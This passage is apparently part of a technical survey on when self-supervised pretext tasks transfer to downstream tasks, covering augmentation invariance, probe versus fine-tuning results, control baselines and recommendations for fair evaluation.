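GSTBench also tracked how well each network solved its own pretext task on the downstream graphs as pretraining went on. GraphMAE's error fell steadily, so its ability to fill in hidden features carried over to graphs it had not trained on. GRACE's error fell much less. VGAE's error jumped early in pretraining and ended close to that of the untrained network. The errors of DGI and link prediction rose on some graphs and fell on others.

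Song and colleagues compared checkpoints within each GraphMAE run and found that lower pretext error generally went with higher probe accuracy, a statistically significant correlation. But accuracy levelled off and sometimes fell while the error kept falling, perhaps because the network was learning quirks of the pretraining graph. They recommend stopping early, although choosing the stopping point again requires some labels. They ran this analysis only for GraphMAE, so it doesn't show whether pretext error would have revealed the problem with DGI.

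A perfect pretext score can mean that the features are useless. The molecule encoder in *Learning the Neighborhood* (2025) learns to match the features of a second, slowly updated encoder through a small predictor network. Without the predictor, the pretext loss fell to zero but downstream performance was poor, presumably because the encoders gave every molecule the same features.

### Adding little and doing harm

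Next-sentence prediction and the weaker graph tasks failed in different ways. BERT learned mainly from predicting masked words while also training the same weights on next-sentence prediction. Next-sentence prediction was easy and mostly repeated what the model already learned from masked words, so removing it in RoBERTa hurt scores little or not at all, and adding it in ALBERT's comparison raised them by 0.2 points. DGI and GRACE had no stronger task to correct the weights if training moved them in an unhelpful direction, and a linear probe can't repair frozen features.

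How well the network performs before pretraining also matters. SentenceBERT had already extracted much of the meaning of each paper or product before the graph network received it, and averaging over neighbours is useful even with random weights. The untrained network reached about 74% on one of the citation graphs, so a pretext task had less room to improve the representations and more room to damage them. The random encoder in Wang and colleagues' study had a similar advantage from its word representations.

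Text tasks can also do harm when used alone. Further training on only writing the next sentence lowered BERT's score by 3.6 points, whereas next-sentence prediction did little harm when combined with masked-word prediction. The two tasks differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a weak task is safer when trained together with a strong one than when it replaces or follows it.

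## Matching views: when invariance discards what the task needs

GRACE, one of the graph methods that did little better than an untrained network, trains features to ignore random changes to a graph, on the assumption that the changes preserve each node's meaning. The image methods that displaced handcrafted pretext tasks rest on the same assumption. They train an encoder to give similar features to two randomly altered copies of a photo, and the designer chooses the alterations. This choice now determines much of what the features capture, as the choice of pretext task used to. For example, features that ignore colour can't help with a task that depends on it.

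### How view matching works

MoCo and SimCLR make two views of each photo by applying two random sets of augmentations. The usual ones are a crop, a horizontal flip, colour jitter (random shifts in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue), an occasional conversion to greyscale and a blur. The encoder computes features for both views, and a small extra network, which researchers later discard, maps them to shorter vectors. Training minimises a contrastive loss much like PIRL's, which makes the vectors for two views of one photo more alike and those for different photos less alike.

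SimSiam uses no other photos and trains a small network to predict one view's features from the other's. Lee, Lee and colleagues explain why this also produces invariance in *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021). The augmentations are random, so the best prediction is the photo's average features over all possible views. The remaining loss is the variance of the features around that average, which shrinks as the features respond less to the augmentations.

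### Losing colour

Two crops of one photo usually have similar colours, so without colour augmentation the network can match them by colour alone. *Planckian Jitter* (Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2022) tested what the network loses when colour augmentation blocks this shortcut. The researchers pretrained a ResNet-18 with SimSiam on CIFAR-100, then trained linear probes on CIFAR-100 and on photos of 102 kinds of flower, all at 32 by 32 pixels.

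| Colour augmentation in pretraining | CIFAR-100 (%) | Flowers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 36.5 |
| Standard (jitter and greyscale) | 59.9 | 30.0 |
| Jitter without greyscale | 42.0 | 37.0 |
| Planckian jitter | 47.3 | 42.8 |
| Standard and Planckian encoders joined | 63.5 | 51.7 |

The standard augmentation raised the CIFAR-100 score by 18 points and lowered the flowers score by 6.5. Leaving out the greyscale step brought both scores back to about where they were with no colour augmentation, so nearly all of both effects depended on that step.

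Zini and colleagues proposed replacing standard colour jitter with Planckian jitter, which changes colours only in ways that real lighting does. It draws a temperature between 3,000 and 15,000 kelvin, uses Planck's law to calculate the colour of light from a body at that temperature, and scales the red, green and blue channels to match. It then varies brightness and contrast. Training with Planckian jitter gave the best score on flower classification of any single encoder, but lost much of the gain that standard colour jitter gave on CIFAR-100.

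The harm to flower classification disappeared at a higher resolution. After ImageNet pretraining at 224 by 224 pixels, the standard augmentation scored higher than Planckian jitter on flowers (93.2% versus 90.3%) but lower on birds (54.5% versus 56.3%) and textures (71.4% versus 77.4%). Zini and colleagues suspect that sharp photos show enough of a flower's shape and texture to identify it without much help from colour.

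Lee and colleagues trained SimSiam encoders on STL-10 with weaker and stronger colour jitter and estimated how much information the features contained about a photo's colour histogram. With stronger jitter, the features contained less colour information, and accuracy on flowers and food was lower.

### Losing orientation

Xiao, Wang and colleagues ran a similar test with rotation in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (2020). They pretrained a ResNet-50 with MoCo on 100 ImageNet classes, then trained two linear probes, one to recognise objects and one to tell which of four angles a photo had been rotated by. Adding random rotations to the augmentations lowered angle accuracy from 61.1% to 43.3% and object accuracy from 81.0% to 79.4%.

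A further experiment gave both views the same rotation, so the loss no longer rewarded features for ignoring the angle. Angle accuracy recovered only to 45.5%, and object accuracy fell further, to 78.1%. Enforced invariance therefore can't be the whole cause. Training on rotated photos seems in itself to change what the encoder records.

### How much two views should share

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, describe the choice of augmentations in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one view reveals about the other. The ideal pair of views shares all the information the downstream task needs and nothing else. If the views share less, the encoder loses some of that information, and if they share more, it also keeps irrelevant detail.

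This predicts an inverted U, with the best transfer at a middle level of shared information. Tian and colleagues tested this by using pairs of 64-pixel patches from the same high-resolution photo as views and increasing the offset between them from 64 to 384 pixels. Probe accuracy on STL-10 and CIFAR-10 rose, peaked at 128 pixels and then fell. Varying the strength of colour jitter or the minimum crop size gave similar curves on ImageNet. Splitting a photo's colour channels into two views gave only one side of the curve until they trained a small network to generate new colour spaces.

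In another experiment, they controlled what the two views shared, using videos of a handwritten digit moving over a background photo. One view was a run of frames, and the other was a later frame altered to keep only chosen factors. The table gives the errors of linear layers trained on the frozen features. Random guessing would give an error of about 90% on both classification tasks.

| Factors the views share | Digit error (%) | Background error (%) | Location error (pixels) |
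|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8 | 88.6 | 13.6 |
| Background | 88.6 | 51.7 | 16.1 |
| Position | 57.9 | 87.6 | 4.0 |
| Digit and position | 14.5 | 88.9 | 13.7 |
| All three | 88.8 | 56.3 | 16.2 |

Features held little about any factor that the views did not share, and they could also lose factors that the views did share. Whenever the views shared the background, the digit and its position almost vanished from the features, probably because the background alone was enough to match the views. The digit crowded out the position in the same way. An encoder can lose information that augmentation leaves unchanged if something easier to match is also present.

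Finding the best level of sharing seems to require labels. When Tian and colleagues trained the colour-space network only to reduce the shared information, it usually removed too much, and the results varied a lot between runs. When they used 5,000 labelled photos to guide the training, the network produced views that raised STL-10 accuracy to 86.0%, from 81.5% with ordinary red, green and blue channels.

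A single set of augmentations can still serve more than one task. Tian and colleagues' strongest mixture, which included PIRL's jigsaw, reached 73.0% on the ImageNet probe with a ResNet-50. An encoder trained on the same mixture for a quarter as long scored 57.6 after fine-tuning on VOC detection, compared with 53.5 for supervised pretraining.

### Tasks with opposite needs

In *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, Ericsson and Gouk (2021) split the standard augmentations into spatial and appearance groups. They pretrained three ResNet-50 encoders on ImageNet with MoCo v2. The spatial encoder used only crops and flips, the appearance encoder used only colour jitter, greyscale and blur, and the default encoder used all five. The table gives each encoder's accuracy on flowers and on Caltech101, a set of object photos. The last column gives R², the share of variation explained, for predicting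 the positions of facial landmarks such as the corners of the eyes.

| Encoder | Flowers | Caltech101 | Face landmarks (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet labels | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| Default | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Spatial | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Appearance | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

The appearance encoder did best on face landmarks but no better than random weights on flowers. The spatial encoder did worse than random weights on landmarks. On rendered scenes with known true values, the spatial encoder's features predicted an object's colour with an R² of 0.93, against 0.56 for the appearance encoder. The appearance encoder was better at predicting the object's position and rotation. The invariances also partly carried over to real changes of viewpoint and lighting, with statistically significant effects in five of eight comparisons.

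However, invariance doesn't explain every row. The default encoder recognised flowers better than the spatial encoder, even though it largely ignored colour and the spatial encoder kept it. Colour augmentation apparently taught the default encoder enough about shape and texture to make up for the lost colour, as in Zini and colleagues' high-resolution test. The appearance encoder's low flower score may also be due to training without crops, which gave its two views the same layout and made them easy to match.

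### How much of a task survives

All of these experiments find the damage after training. *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* (Luthra, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) derives how much of a task an idealised form of view matching preserves. Its theory concerns pairs of views, while other theories concern pretext tasks that predict a label.

Take a yes-or-no downstream task in which both answers are equally common, and code the label Y as +1 or −1. The label score of an image x is

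η(x) = E[ Y | X = x ]

It is close to +1 or −1 if the image settles the answer, and 0 if the image gives no clue. Now take the encoder's r features and find the weighted sum of them that comes closest to η. Call it Πη. The recoverability of the task is

B = ‖Πη‖² = average over images of (Πη(x))²

B is the share of the label's variation that a linear regression on the features would explain. It is 0 when no weighted sum of the features is correlated with the label, and 1 when some weighted sum reproduces the label perfectly.

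The next step assumes whitened features, rescaled so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two are correlated. The two classes then have means w and −w, with ‖w‖² = B, so the squared distance between them is 4B. The total variance along the line joining the means is 1. The gap between the classes accounts for B of it, which leaves 1 − B within the classes. The directional spread adds up this within-class variance over the two classes and divides by the squared distance:

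2(1 − B) / 4B = (1 − B) / (2B)

It is about 0.06 when B = 0.9 and about 1.17 when B = 0.3. Images of the same class may still vary widely in every other direction without causing problems.

Luthra and colleagues then bound the error of a simple classifier. It averages the features of m labelled examples per class and gives each new image the class with the nearer average. Its expected error is at most

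(1 − B) + (r − B)/m + (1 − B)/(1 − B + 2mB)

The first term reflects the label information missing from the features. The second comes from estimating the averages with few examples and grows with the number of features. The third bounds the chance that the estimated direction from one class to the other points the wrong way.

Suppose there are 8 feature dimensions and 100 labelled examples per class. If B = 0.9, the terms are 0.1, 0.071 and 0.0006, so the classifier errs at most about 17% of the time. If B = 0.3, the terms are 0.7, 0.077 and 0.012, so the bound rises to about 79%. Guessing is wrong only half the time, so this bound doesn't show that the classifier beats guessing, though it may.

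B depends on the augmentations through stability. Some functions of an image, such as one that detects a smile, keep nearly the same value when the augmentations change, while one that measures hue changes a lot under colour jitter. Luthra and colleagues show that training whitened features to agree across views selects the r most stable functions, ψ₁ to ψ_r. Then

B = β₁² + … + β_r²

where β_j is the average of η(x)·ψ_j(x), the overlap between the label score and the j-th function. A task survives to the extent that its label score lies in these stable directions. In their example, an encoder trained on colour-augmented faces might keep the smile and lose the hair colour.

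Experiments testing the theory used CelebA, about 200,000 face photos labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, with two encoders trained on these photos and three pretrained on ImageNet. B varied widely between attributes. For the most recoverable ones, it came close to 1 with a moderate number of dimensions, while the average over all 40 stayed lower. Spreads predicted from one part of the data matched those measured on another part over more than two orders of magnitude. Since the formula is exact for whitened features, this match mainly confirms that B can be estimated reliably.

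The classifier's error never exceeded the bound. For telling men from women, the bound was 0.490 with one example per class and 0.161 with 500. Three earlier bounds were still above 2 with 500 examples, which makes them useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The 0.490 bound must come from a single feature dimension, because with two or more the bound's second term alone would be at least 1.

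The link to stability has more limited support. Luthra and colleagues identified the stable directions from pairs of views, without labels, and recalculated B from those directions alone. For the ImageNet encoders, the median difference from the directly measured B was below 0.05. For the encoders trained on CelebA, the stable directions spanned nearly the whole output, so the two values were almost bound to agree. The study didn't vary the augmentations in pretraining, so it doesn't test whether removing colour jitter would raise B for hair colour. Calculating B for a task also requires labels for that task.

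### Keeping what the augmentations would remove

One response to these results is that an encoder can learn several invariances separately. Xiao and colleagues' method, leave-one-out contrastive learning (LooC), gives the encoder several output spaces. One is invariant to every augmentation, and each of the others is invariant to all but one. To train the colour-sensitive space, LooC makes an extra view with the same colour jitter as the first view and new random values for the other augmentations. The shared encoder must keep enough information for all the spaces.

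With colour and rotation spaces, accuracy on 1,010 species of plants and animals rose from 36.2% for MoCo to 44.0%, and on birds from 36.7% to 39.6%. On the 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 79.2%. Joining the features of all the spaces raised ImageNet accuracy to 81.2%, but made the representation longer.

LooC needs four views per image here instead of two, but the extra views add little computation because they pass only through a second network that receives no gradients. Part of its advantage comes from the added augmentations. When Xiao and colleagues gave plain MoCo the same colour, rotation and texture augmentations, LooC's lead in classifying species shrank to 2.2 points. The two tied at 72.1% on flowers with five examples per class, and LooC did worse than MoCo on corrupted photos.

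Lee and colleagues' AugSelf is cheaper. It keeps the usual two views and adds a small network that predicts how their augmentations differed, for example how far apart the crops were:

L = L_SimSiam + λ · L_AugSelf

For a ResNet-18 trained with SimSiam on STL-10, AugSelf raised accuracy on flowers from 59.2% to 72.2% and on food from 34.0% to 41.6%. It helped in nearly every case across 11 datasets and two view-matching methods, each with two encoders. It works only for augmentations whose settings can be written as numbers.

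The augmentation to predict also has to suit the downstream task, as with any handcrafted pretext task. Lee and colleagues trained encoders on the prediction tasks alone, without view matching. On flowers, predicting colour jitter gave 54.4%, close to SimSiam's 59.2%. Predicting flips gave 13.0% and predicting blur gave 17.2%, well below the 26.1% for random weights.

Another option is to train separate encoders and join their features. Ericsson and Gouk's three joined encoders reached an R² of 0.65 on face landmarks, compared with 0.52 for three default encoders joined in the same way, and nearly matched the default encoder on recognition. Zini and colleagues also improved results on all their datasets by joining a standard encoder with a Planckian one. This approach requires training and running two or three networks that partly learn the same things.

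Redundancy can also arise within a single encoder. *Soft Task-Aware Routing of Experts for Equivariant Representation Learning* (2025) reports that separate output modules for invariant and covariant training tend to learn the same information, and proposes a routing scheme to divide the work between them. A different Lee and colleagues (2026) instead keep the covariant part in a middle layer, as described for jigsaw puzzles.

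### Dropping the augmentations

Most of the experiments so far used ResNets and at most 1.28 million photos. In *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024) tested whether augmentations matter as much for DINOv2. They pretrained a large vision transformer on the full ImageNet collection using only cropping and masking, without colour changes, flips, blur or even random zoom. The model reached 84.0% on the ImageNet probe, whereas earlier experiments had found that removing a single augmentation could lower accuracy by ten points or more.

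Moutakanni and colleagues also trained a version that applied the same colour changes to both views, to separate the effect of invariance from that of variety. The network still gets more varied images, but the loss no longer rewards it for ignoring the changes. Both versions scored well above 80% whether they trained on 1 million, 14 million or 142 million photos, with the standard version slightly ahead. The researchers conclude that augmentations help mainly by enlarging the dataset, and that invariance is secondary.

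The crop-only encoder beat the standard one on five of six datasets of images unlike the training photos, by 0.2 to 2.5 points. Two of the six were satellite datasets and four were medical, and the largest gain was on a set of medical scans. Augmentations still helped elsewhere, such as on traffic signs, where removing everything except crops and random zoom lowered accuracy from 80.3% to 76.3%.

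The approach needs a large and varied dataset, long training and careful tuning, and Moutakanni and colleagues warn that experiments with less computing power can lead to the opposite conclusion. Cropping is still an augmentation, and it trains the encoder to match different parts of a photo. That kind of invariance hurt performance on face landmarks in Ericsson and Gouk's test. DINOv2 also predicts the features of masked patches, which may help it keep local detail.

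## How the choice of downstream test changes the verdict

Whether Moutakanni and colleagues' crop-only encoder was better than the standard one depended on the test images. Any claim that a pretext task transfers poorly also depends on the test images, as well as on the downstream task, the number of labels, whether the encoder stays frozen, and the baseline. Pretext accuracy is an unreliable guide to encoder quality, and a single downstream score can be almost as misleading.

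### Counting the labels that pretraining saves

People who pretrain a network usually want to spend less on labels. Newell and Deng (2020), in *How Useful is Self-Supervised Pretraining for Visual Tasks?*, measured the saving directly. Suppose a pretrained network reaches some accuracy after fine-tuning on n labelled examples, and a network trained from scratch needs n̂ examples to match it. The utility of pretraining is

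U(n) = n̂/n − 1

If the pretrained network does as well with 100 labels as one without pretraining does with 500, the utility is 4. If pretraining saves no labels, the utility is 0.

To get as many labels as they liked, they rendered images of objects floating in empty space, from ten classes such as cars, chairs and lamps. They could make the images harder by adding textures, breaking the link between an object's class and its colour, or varying the viewpoint or lighting. Most of their 15 datasets had 240,000 images. They pretrained small ResNets with rotation prediction, a variational autoencoder (VAE) and two contrastive methods, CMC and AMDIM. CMC matches the lightness of an image to its colours, and AMDIM matches two augmented copies of an image. The downstream tasks were classifying the object, telling which way its top faces, segmenting a scene and estimating depth.

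All four methods helped when labels were scarce, and their utility fell towards zero as labels were added. In most cases pretraining did not raise the highest accuracy the network could reach, since the network trained from scratch caught up while both were still improving. Newell and Deng concluded that pretraining mainly reduces overfitting. The fall in utility may be partly due to their design. The labelled examples came from the same pool of images used for pretraining, so once most of the pool had labels, pretraining added few extra images.

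The best method depended on the task. On the hardest images, CMC did best at object classification and pose estimation, rotation at segmentation, and AMDIM at depth estimation. How useful a method was also depended on what made the images hard. CMC was more useful with random textures and less useful with varied viewpoints, while the reverse was true of AMDIM.

Newell and Deng also froze the encoders and used all the labels to train a linear probe to name the objects. The table gives the probe's accuracy on the easiest and hardest images.

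| Method | Easiest images (%) | Hardest images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training with labels, nothing frozen | 98.5 | 91.5 |
| AMDIM | 96.9 | 74.5 |
| CMC | 88.7 | 69.0 |
| VAE | 71.7 | 31.5 |
| Rotation | 31.4 | 32.9 |

AMDIM had the highest probe accuracy, but after fine-tuning it was consistently less useful than CMC and rotation. A researcher who relied on the probe would have chosen AMDIM over rotation, which trailed it by more than 40 points but saved more labels. One likely reason the two tests disagree is that the last layers specialise in the pretext task, which hurts a probe but which fine-tuning can undo. When Newell and Deng froze part of the network, accuracy fell as they froze more of it, although some freezing helped with 100 to 250 labels.

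The utility of pretraining was always higher with a ResNet-50 than with the small ResNet, partly because the larger network did worse when trained from scratch on few labels. A study that uses only a small network can therefore make a pretext task look less useful than it is for larger networks.

### What an ImageNet score predicts

Most papers on self-supervised learning report a linear probe on ImageNet, and readers tend to treat the score as a general measure of quality. In *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (2020), Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales tested whether this score predicts performance on other tasks. They downloaded 13 self-supervised ResNet-50 encoders pretrained on ImageNet and ran them and a supervised baseline on 40 downstream tasks. They converted each accuracy p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because a one-point gain means more near 100% than near 50%, and then correlated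 the encoders' ImageNet accuracies with their downstream scores. The table gives the correlations they published in 2021.

| Downstream test | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Recognition, many labels, linear probe | 0.93 |
| Recognition, many labels, fine-tuned | 0.86 |
| Recognition, few labels, everyday photos | 0.83 |
| Recognition, few labels, crop diseases, satellite and medical images | 0.61 |
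| Object detection, encoder mostly frozen | 0.79 |
| Object detection, fine-tuned | 0.33 |
| Surface direction | 0.43 |
| Segmentation | 0.19 |

ImageNet accuracy is a good guide to how well an encoder recognises objects in other photos, but a much weaker one for tasks that depend on where things are. With so few encoders, a correlation below about 0.5 could easily be chance, so the figures for fine-tuned detection, surface direction and segmentation do not establish a link. There was no correlation on skin lesions, which have little structure in common with ImageNet photos.

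An encoder's rank on segmentation can differ greatly from its rank on recognition. PCL-v1, a method that groups similar photos, had the worst average of the 14 encoders on the recognition probes but the best segmentation score. The supervised encoder was second from last on segmentation. Goyal and colleagues found a similar split in 2019: jigsaw features beat supervised ones at predicting surface direction but did worse at recognition.

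The number of labels can reverse a comparison even on one dataset. Ericsson and colleagues tested encoders on telling apart five aircraft models, with 20 labelled photos of each. The supervised encoder was right 68.9% of the time, and the best self-supervised encoder, BYOL, 62.7%. With the full training set and a linear probe over all the aircraft models, the supervised encoder reached 43.6% and the best self-supervised encoder 54.5%. After fine-tuning, the supervised encoder was ahead again, by 0.4 points. The few-label test also used a simpler classifier, which assigns each photo to the class with the nearest average features, so the number of labels was not the only difference.

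Ericsson and colleagues' detection results disagree with an earlier study of PIRL. Misra and van der Maaten reported that PIRL beat supervised pretraining on Pascal VOC detection, 54.0 to 52.6. In Ericsson and colleagues' test, fine-tuned PIRL scored 45.1 and the supervised encoder 53.3. Their copy of PIRL was slightly weaker, with 61.7% on ImageNet instead of 63.6%, but that difference seems too small to explain the gap. The detector settings are a more likely cause. MoCo v2 scored 54.2 with most of its encoder frozen and only 44.7 after fine-tuning, which suggests that the fine-tuning recipe worked badly for some encoders.

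Ericsson and colleagues used the same detector recipe for every encoder, which makes the comparison consistent but not necessarily fair. Goyal and colleagues, who distrusted full fine-tuning, had also asked for settings that are fair to every method.

### When pretraining makes detection worse

Pretraining can also fall behind training from scratch for reasons unrelated to the pretext task. In *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training*, Zoph, Ghiasi and colleagues (2020) trained object detectors on COCO, a set of 118,000 labelled photos, training each one until it stopped improving. They varied the number of labels and the strength of the augmentations.

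With all the labels, supervised pretraining on ImageNet raised average precision by 0.3 under the weakest augmentation (flips and crops) and lowered it by 1.0 under the strongest. The next table keeps the strongest augmentation and varies the number of labels. Its last column shows self-training, in which a detector is first trained on COCO and used to label the ImageNet photos, and a second detector is then trained on both sets.

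| COCO labels used | From scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet labels | Self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30.7 | 33.3 | 34.1 |
| 50% | 39.6 | 38.8 | 41.4 |
| 100% | 44.3 | 43.3 | 45.6 |

These detectors started from supervised features. Zoph and colleagues tested only one self-supervised method, SimCLR, on a ResNet-50 with all the labels and the strongest augmentation. Training from scratch scored 41.1, while SimCLR and supervised pretraining both scored 40.4. Since supervised pretraining lost just as much, it would be wrong to blame the loss on SimCLR's pretext task, view matching. They did not test handcrafted tasks such as rotation or jigsaw, which might have lost more.

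"Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training" suggests that pretraining can fail to transfer because it takes no account of the later task. Features that are good for classifying ImageNet photos may discard the position of objects, which a detector needs. One experiment gives some support for this. Training a detector from random weights on COCO and ImageNet classification at the same time, with 20% of the COCO labels, raised its average precision by 2.9 points, slightly more than the 2.6 points from pretraining on ImageNet first.

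The finding applies to large labelled sets. On Pascal VOC segmentation, with only about 1,500 labelled training photos, a network without pretraining scored 41.5, while networks that started from the best pretrained checkpoint scored 85 or more. Pretraining also made training 1.3 to 8 times faster, even where it did not improve the result.

A claim that an encoder does worse than training from scratch needs to specify the label count and the augmentation used. An old from-scratch baseline with weak augmentation will make a pretext task look better than it is, while a strong modern baseline can make almost any pretraining look useless.

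### Weak under a probe, strong after fine-tuning

Masked autoencoders (MAE) divide opinion because they score much lower on a linear probe than after fine-tuning. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) cut each photo into patches, hid 75% of them, and trained an encoder on the visible ones. A small decoder, discarded after pretraining, filled in the missing pixels. With a large vision transformer, MAE reached 73.5% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear probe and 84.9% with fine-tuning. The same network trained from scratch reached 82.5%.

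The table compares four methods on a smaller transformer. The fine-tuning and detection scores come from He and colleagues, and the probe scores come from *Stare at What You See* (2022). BEiT also hides patches, but it predicts codes that a separate network computes for them.

| Pretraining | ImageNet probe (%) | ImageNet fine-tuned (%) | COCO detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 78.2 | 82.8 | – |
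| MoCo v3 | 76.7 | 83.2 | 47.9 |
| MAE | 68.0 | 83.6 | 50.3 |
| BEiT | 56.7 | 83.2 | 49.8 |

The methods differ by more than 20 points under the probe and by less than one under fine-tuning. On detection, the two methods that score lower under the probe beat MoCo v3, which scored 47.9, the same as supervised pretraining. Kaiming He and colleagues compared only pretrained detectors here, so by Zoph and colleagues' standard the detection scores don't show how much pretraining helped.

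To find out what linear probing didn't measure, He and colleagues fine-tuned only the last few of the large transformer's 24 blocks. Fine-tuning one block raised accuracy from 73.5% to 81.0%, and fine-tuning four or six came close to the accuracy of full fine-tuning. MoCo v3 had a higher probe score than MAE, but it was less accurate once even one block was fine-tuned, and trailed by 2.6 points with four. MAE's features evidently contain the information about classes, but in a form that a linear layer can't use. Larsson and colleagues had similarly described their colorization features as partly latent.

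The design of the pretext task also affects the two scores differently. With a decoder of one block instead of eight, the probe score fell from 73.5% to 65.5%, while the fine-tuning score hardly changed (84.8% against 84.9%). According to He and colleagues, the last layers before the output specialise in reconstructing pixels, so if the decoder is too shallow, the end of the encoder has to do some of that work. A probe then has to use those specialised features as they are, whereas fine-tuning can adapt them. Changing the share of hidden patches also moved the probe score by up to about 20 points and the fine-tuning score by much less.

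Choosing a decoder by its probe score gives almost no information about fine-tuning performance. The probe is still useful because some users need frozen features, for instance to run many tasks on one encoder.

*Masked Siamese Networks for Label-Efficient Learning* (2022) reports that retraining the last block generally helps MAE when labels are scarce too, but the largest model overfitted so badly that it did no better than guessing. Only a linear probe was usable with that model. Whether the same encoder looks better frozen or fine-tuned can therefore depend on how many labels the tester has.

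Newer image encoders have reduced the conflict. DINOv3 does very well on detection and segmentation with its encoder frozen, and masked prediction did better under a segmentation probe when its targets came from hidden layers instead of pixels. Predicting masked content therefore does not always lead to a low probe score, though using pixels as the target seems to make one likely.

### Time series

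In a recent benchmark outside vision, the tests disagreed widely even with the network held fixed. In *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?*, Major, Razmadze and Shavit (2026) pretrained the same eight-layer transformer with seven methods on about 680,000 series. The methods included masked autoencoding, predicting the next stretch of a series, DINO, and the view-matching method LeJEPA.

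Each kind of test had its own control. For each test, the table counts the pairs of one method and one dataset in which pretraining beat the control for that test.

| Downstream task | Linear probe, wins over a random encoder | Fine-tuning, wins over training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 29 of 63 | 42 of 63 |
| Anomaly detection, event-wise score | 33 of 35 | 24 of 35 |
| Anomaly detection, point-adjusted score | 19 of 35 | 21 of 35 |
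| Forecasting | 9 of 49 | 3 of 35 |

On classification, the linear probe suggests that pretraining beats the control only about half the time, while under fine-tuning it wins two times out of three. On forecasting, it loses under both tests. The counts weigh small and large wins equally, and the pairs are not independent, since seven methods share each dataset and its control. Still, the difference between classification and forecasting is too large to be explained by how the wins were counted.

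The choice of metric matters for anomaly detection. Under the point-adjusted score, a whole anomalous stretch counts as detected if the method flags any moment in it. The event-wise score is based on how many stretches the method finds and how many false alarms it raises. Under a probe, pretraining nearly always won on the event-wise score but won only slightly more than half the time on the point-adjusted score.

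LeJEPA showed the opposite pattern to MAE on images. It was the most accurate method on five of the nine classification datasets under the probe, but on only two after fine-tuning. It never beat the random encoder at forecasting. Major and colleagues suggest that its training separates classes well but discards the fine continuity needed to extend a curve. A diffusion method, which learns to remove noise from a series, forecast less accurately than random features when the layer on top was linear, but had the lowest error on roughly 90% of the datasets when that layer was replaced with a small nonlinear network.

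The pretext task may not be the main reason forecasting failed. Encoders pretrained on series from the same source as the downstream data beat those pretrained on the general collection in 34 of 49 pairs. Network depth may also have contributed, since a two-layer transformer beat the eight-layer one in 14 of 21 comparisons, although each comparison used a single run.

### Control baselines

A network's design can account for much of the performance that a paper credits to its pretext task. In *Probing the State of the Art* (2019), untrained versions of several self-supervised networks all did better than an untrained ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *FinRegimeBench* (2026) tested methods for sorting periods of financial markets into types. In an earlier round of its evaluation, untrained networks and principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data, matched or beat several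 trained methods.

Atanov, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Simple Control Baselines for Evaluating Transfer Learning*, proposed reporting three controls with every result:

- A blind guess ignores the input and always gives the single answer with the lowest average error, such as the most common class.
- The scratch control is training from scratch on the same labelled examples.
- The maximal-supervision control also starts from random weights but uses a very large labelled set, to estimate the best achievable result.

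They illustrate the need for a blind-guess baseline with a classifier that is right 90% of the time, which is excellent if there are 1,000 equally common classes but worthless if 90% of the images belong to one class. When they compared two published sets of depth-estimation results, they concluded that all the pretrained models in one set had performed at the level of a blind guess, which was not apparent from that set's tables.

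The controls fit into one formula. If R is the average error on test data, the calibrated risk of a pretrained model f is

cR = (R_f − R_max) / (R_blind − R_max)

Calibrated risk is 0 for a model as good as maximal supervision and 1 for one no better than a blind guess. If the blind guess has an error of 0.50, maximal supervision 0.10 and the pretrained model 0.20, the pretrained model's calibrated risk is (0.20 − 0.10)/(0.50 − 0.10) = 0.25. If the scratch control has an error of 0.30, its calibrated risk is 0.50, so pretraining has removed half of the scratch control's avoidable error. This scale makes results from depth estimation and classification comparable.

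Since the ranking of methods can change with the number of labels, Atanov and colleagues recommend plotting calibrated risk over a range of training sizes. The range should start where the control trained from scratch is barely better than a blind guess and end where it approaches the performance reached with maximal supervision. A summary score measures the improvement over scratch across the range. By this standard, they found that the self-supervised methods of the time helped more with image classification than with tasks that need a prediction for every pixel.

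On a small dataset such as CIFAR-100, the maximal-supervision control gives only an approximate zero point for the scale, because there are too few labels to estimate the best achievable result. A pretrained model could therefore score below 0.

### What a fair test reports

No single study above settles how to test a pretext task, but their disagreements point to what a reader needs in order to interpret a claim of poor transfer:

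- **The matching control**, which is random features for a probe and training from scratch for fine-tuning. The scratch network needs equally good augmentation and enough time to stop improving.
- **Several label counts**, from very few up to the point where the scratch control catches up, if there are enough labels to reach it.
- **Frozen and fine-tuned scores.** Major and colleagues also recommend a small nonlinear network on frozen features, which would have changed the verdict on their diffusion method.
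- **More than one kind of task.** Goyal and colleagues' suite of nine included recognition, detection, scene geometry and navigation.
- **How the researchers chose settings and checkpoints.** Ericsson and colleagues decided not to compare their surface-direction scores with Goyal and colleagues' because the earlier study had picked its checkpoints using the test data.
- **The spread between repeated runs.** In the time-series benchmark, pretraining for twice as long seemed to improve anomaly detection, until Major and colleagues counted differences of a point or less as ties.

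## Theories of which pretext tasks should transfer

We have to finish pretraining before even a fair downstream test can show whether a pretext task transfers. A theory could in principle predict this earlier, from how the pretext label relates to the input and to the downstream label. *Predicting What You Already Know Helps* (Lee, Lei and colleagues, 2020) develops one such theory. The negative result and some of the newer methods below address the problem it describes.

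### Conditional independence

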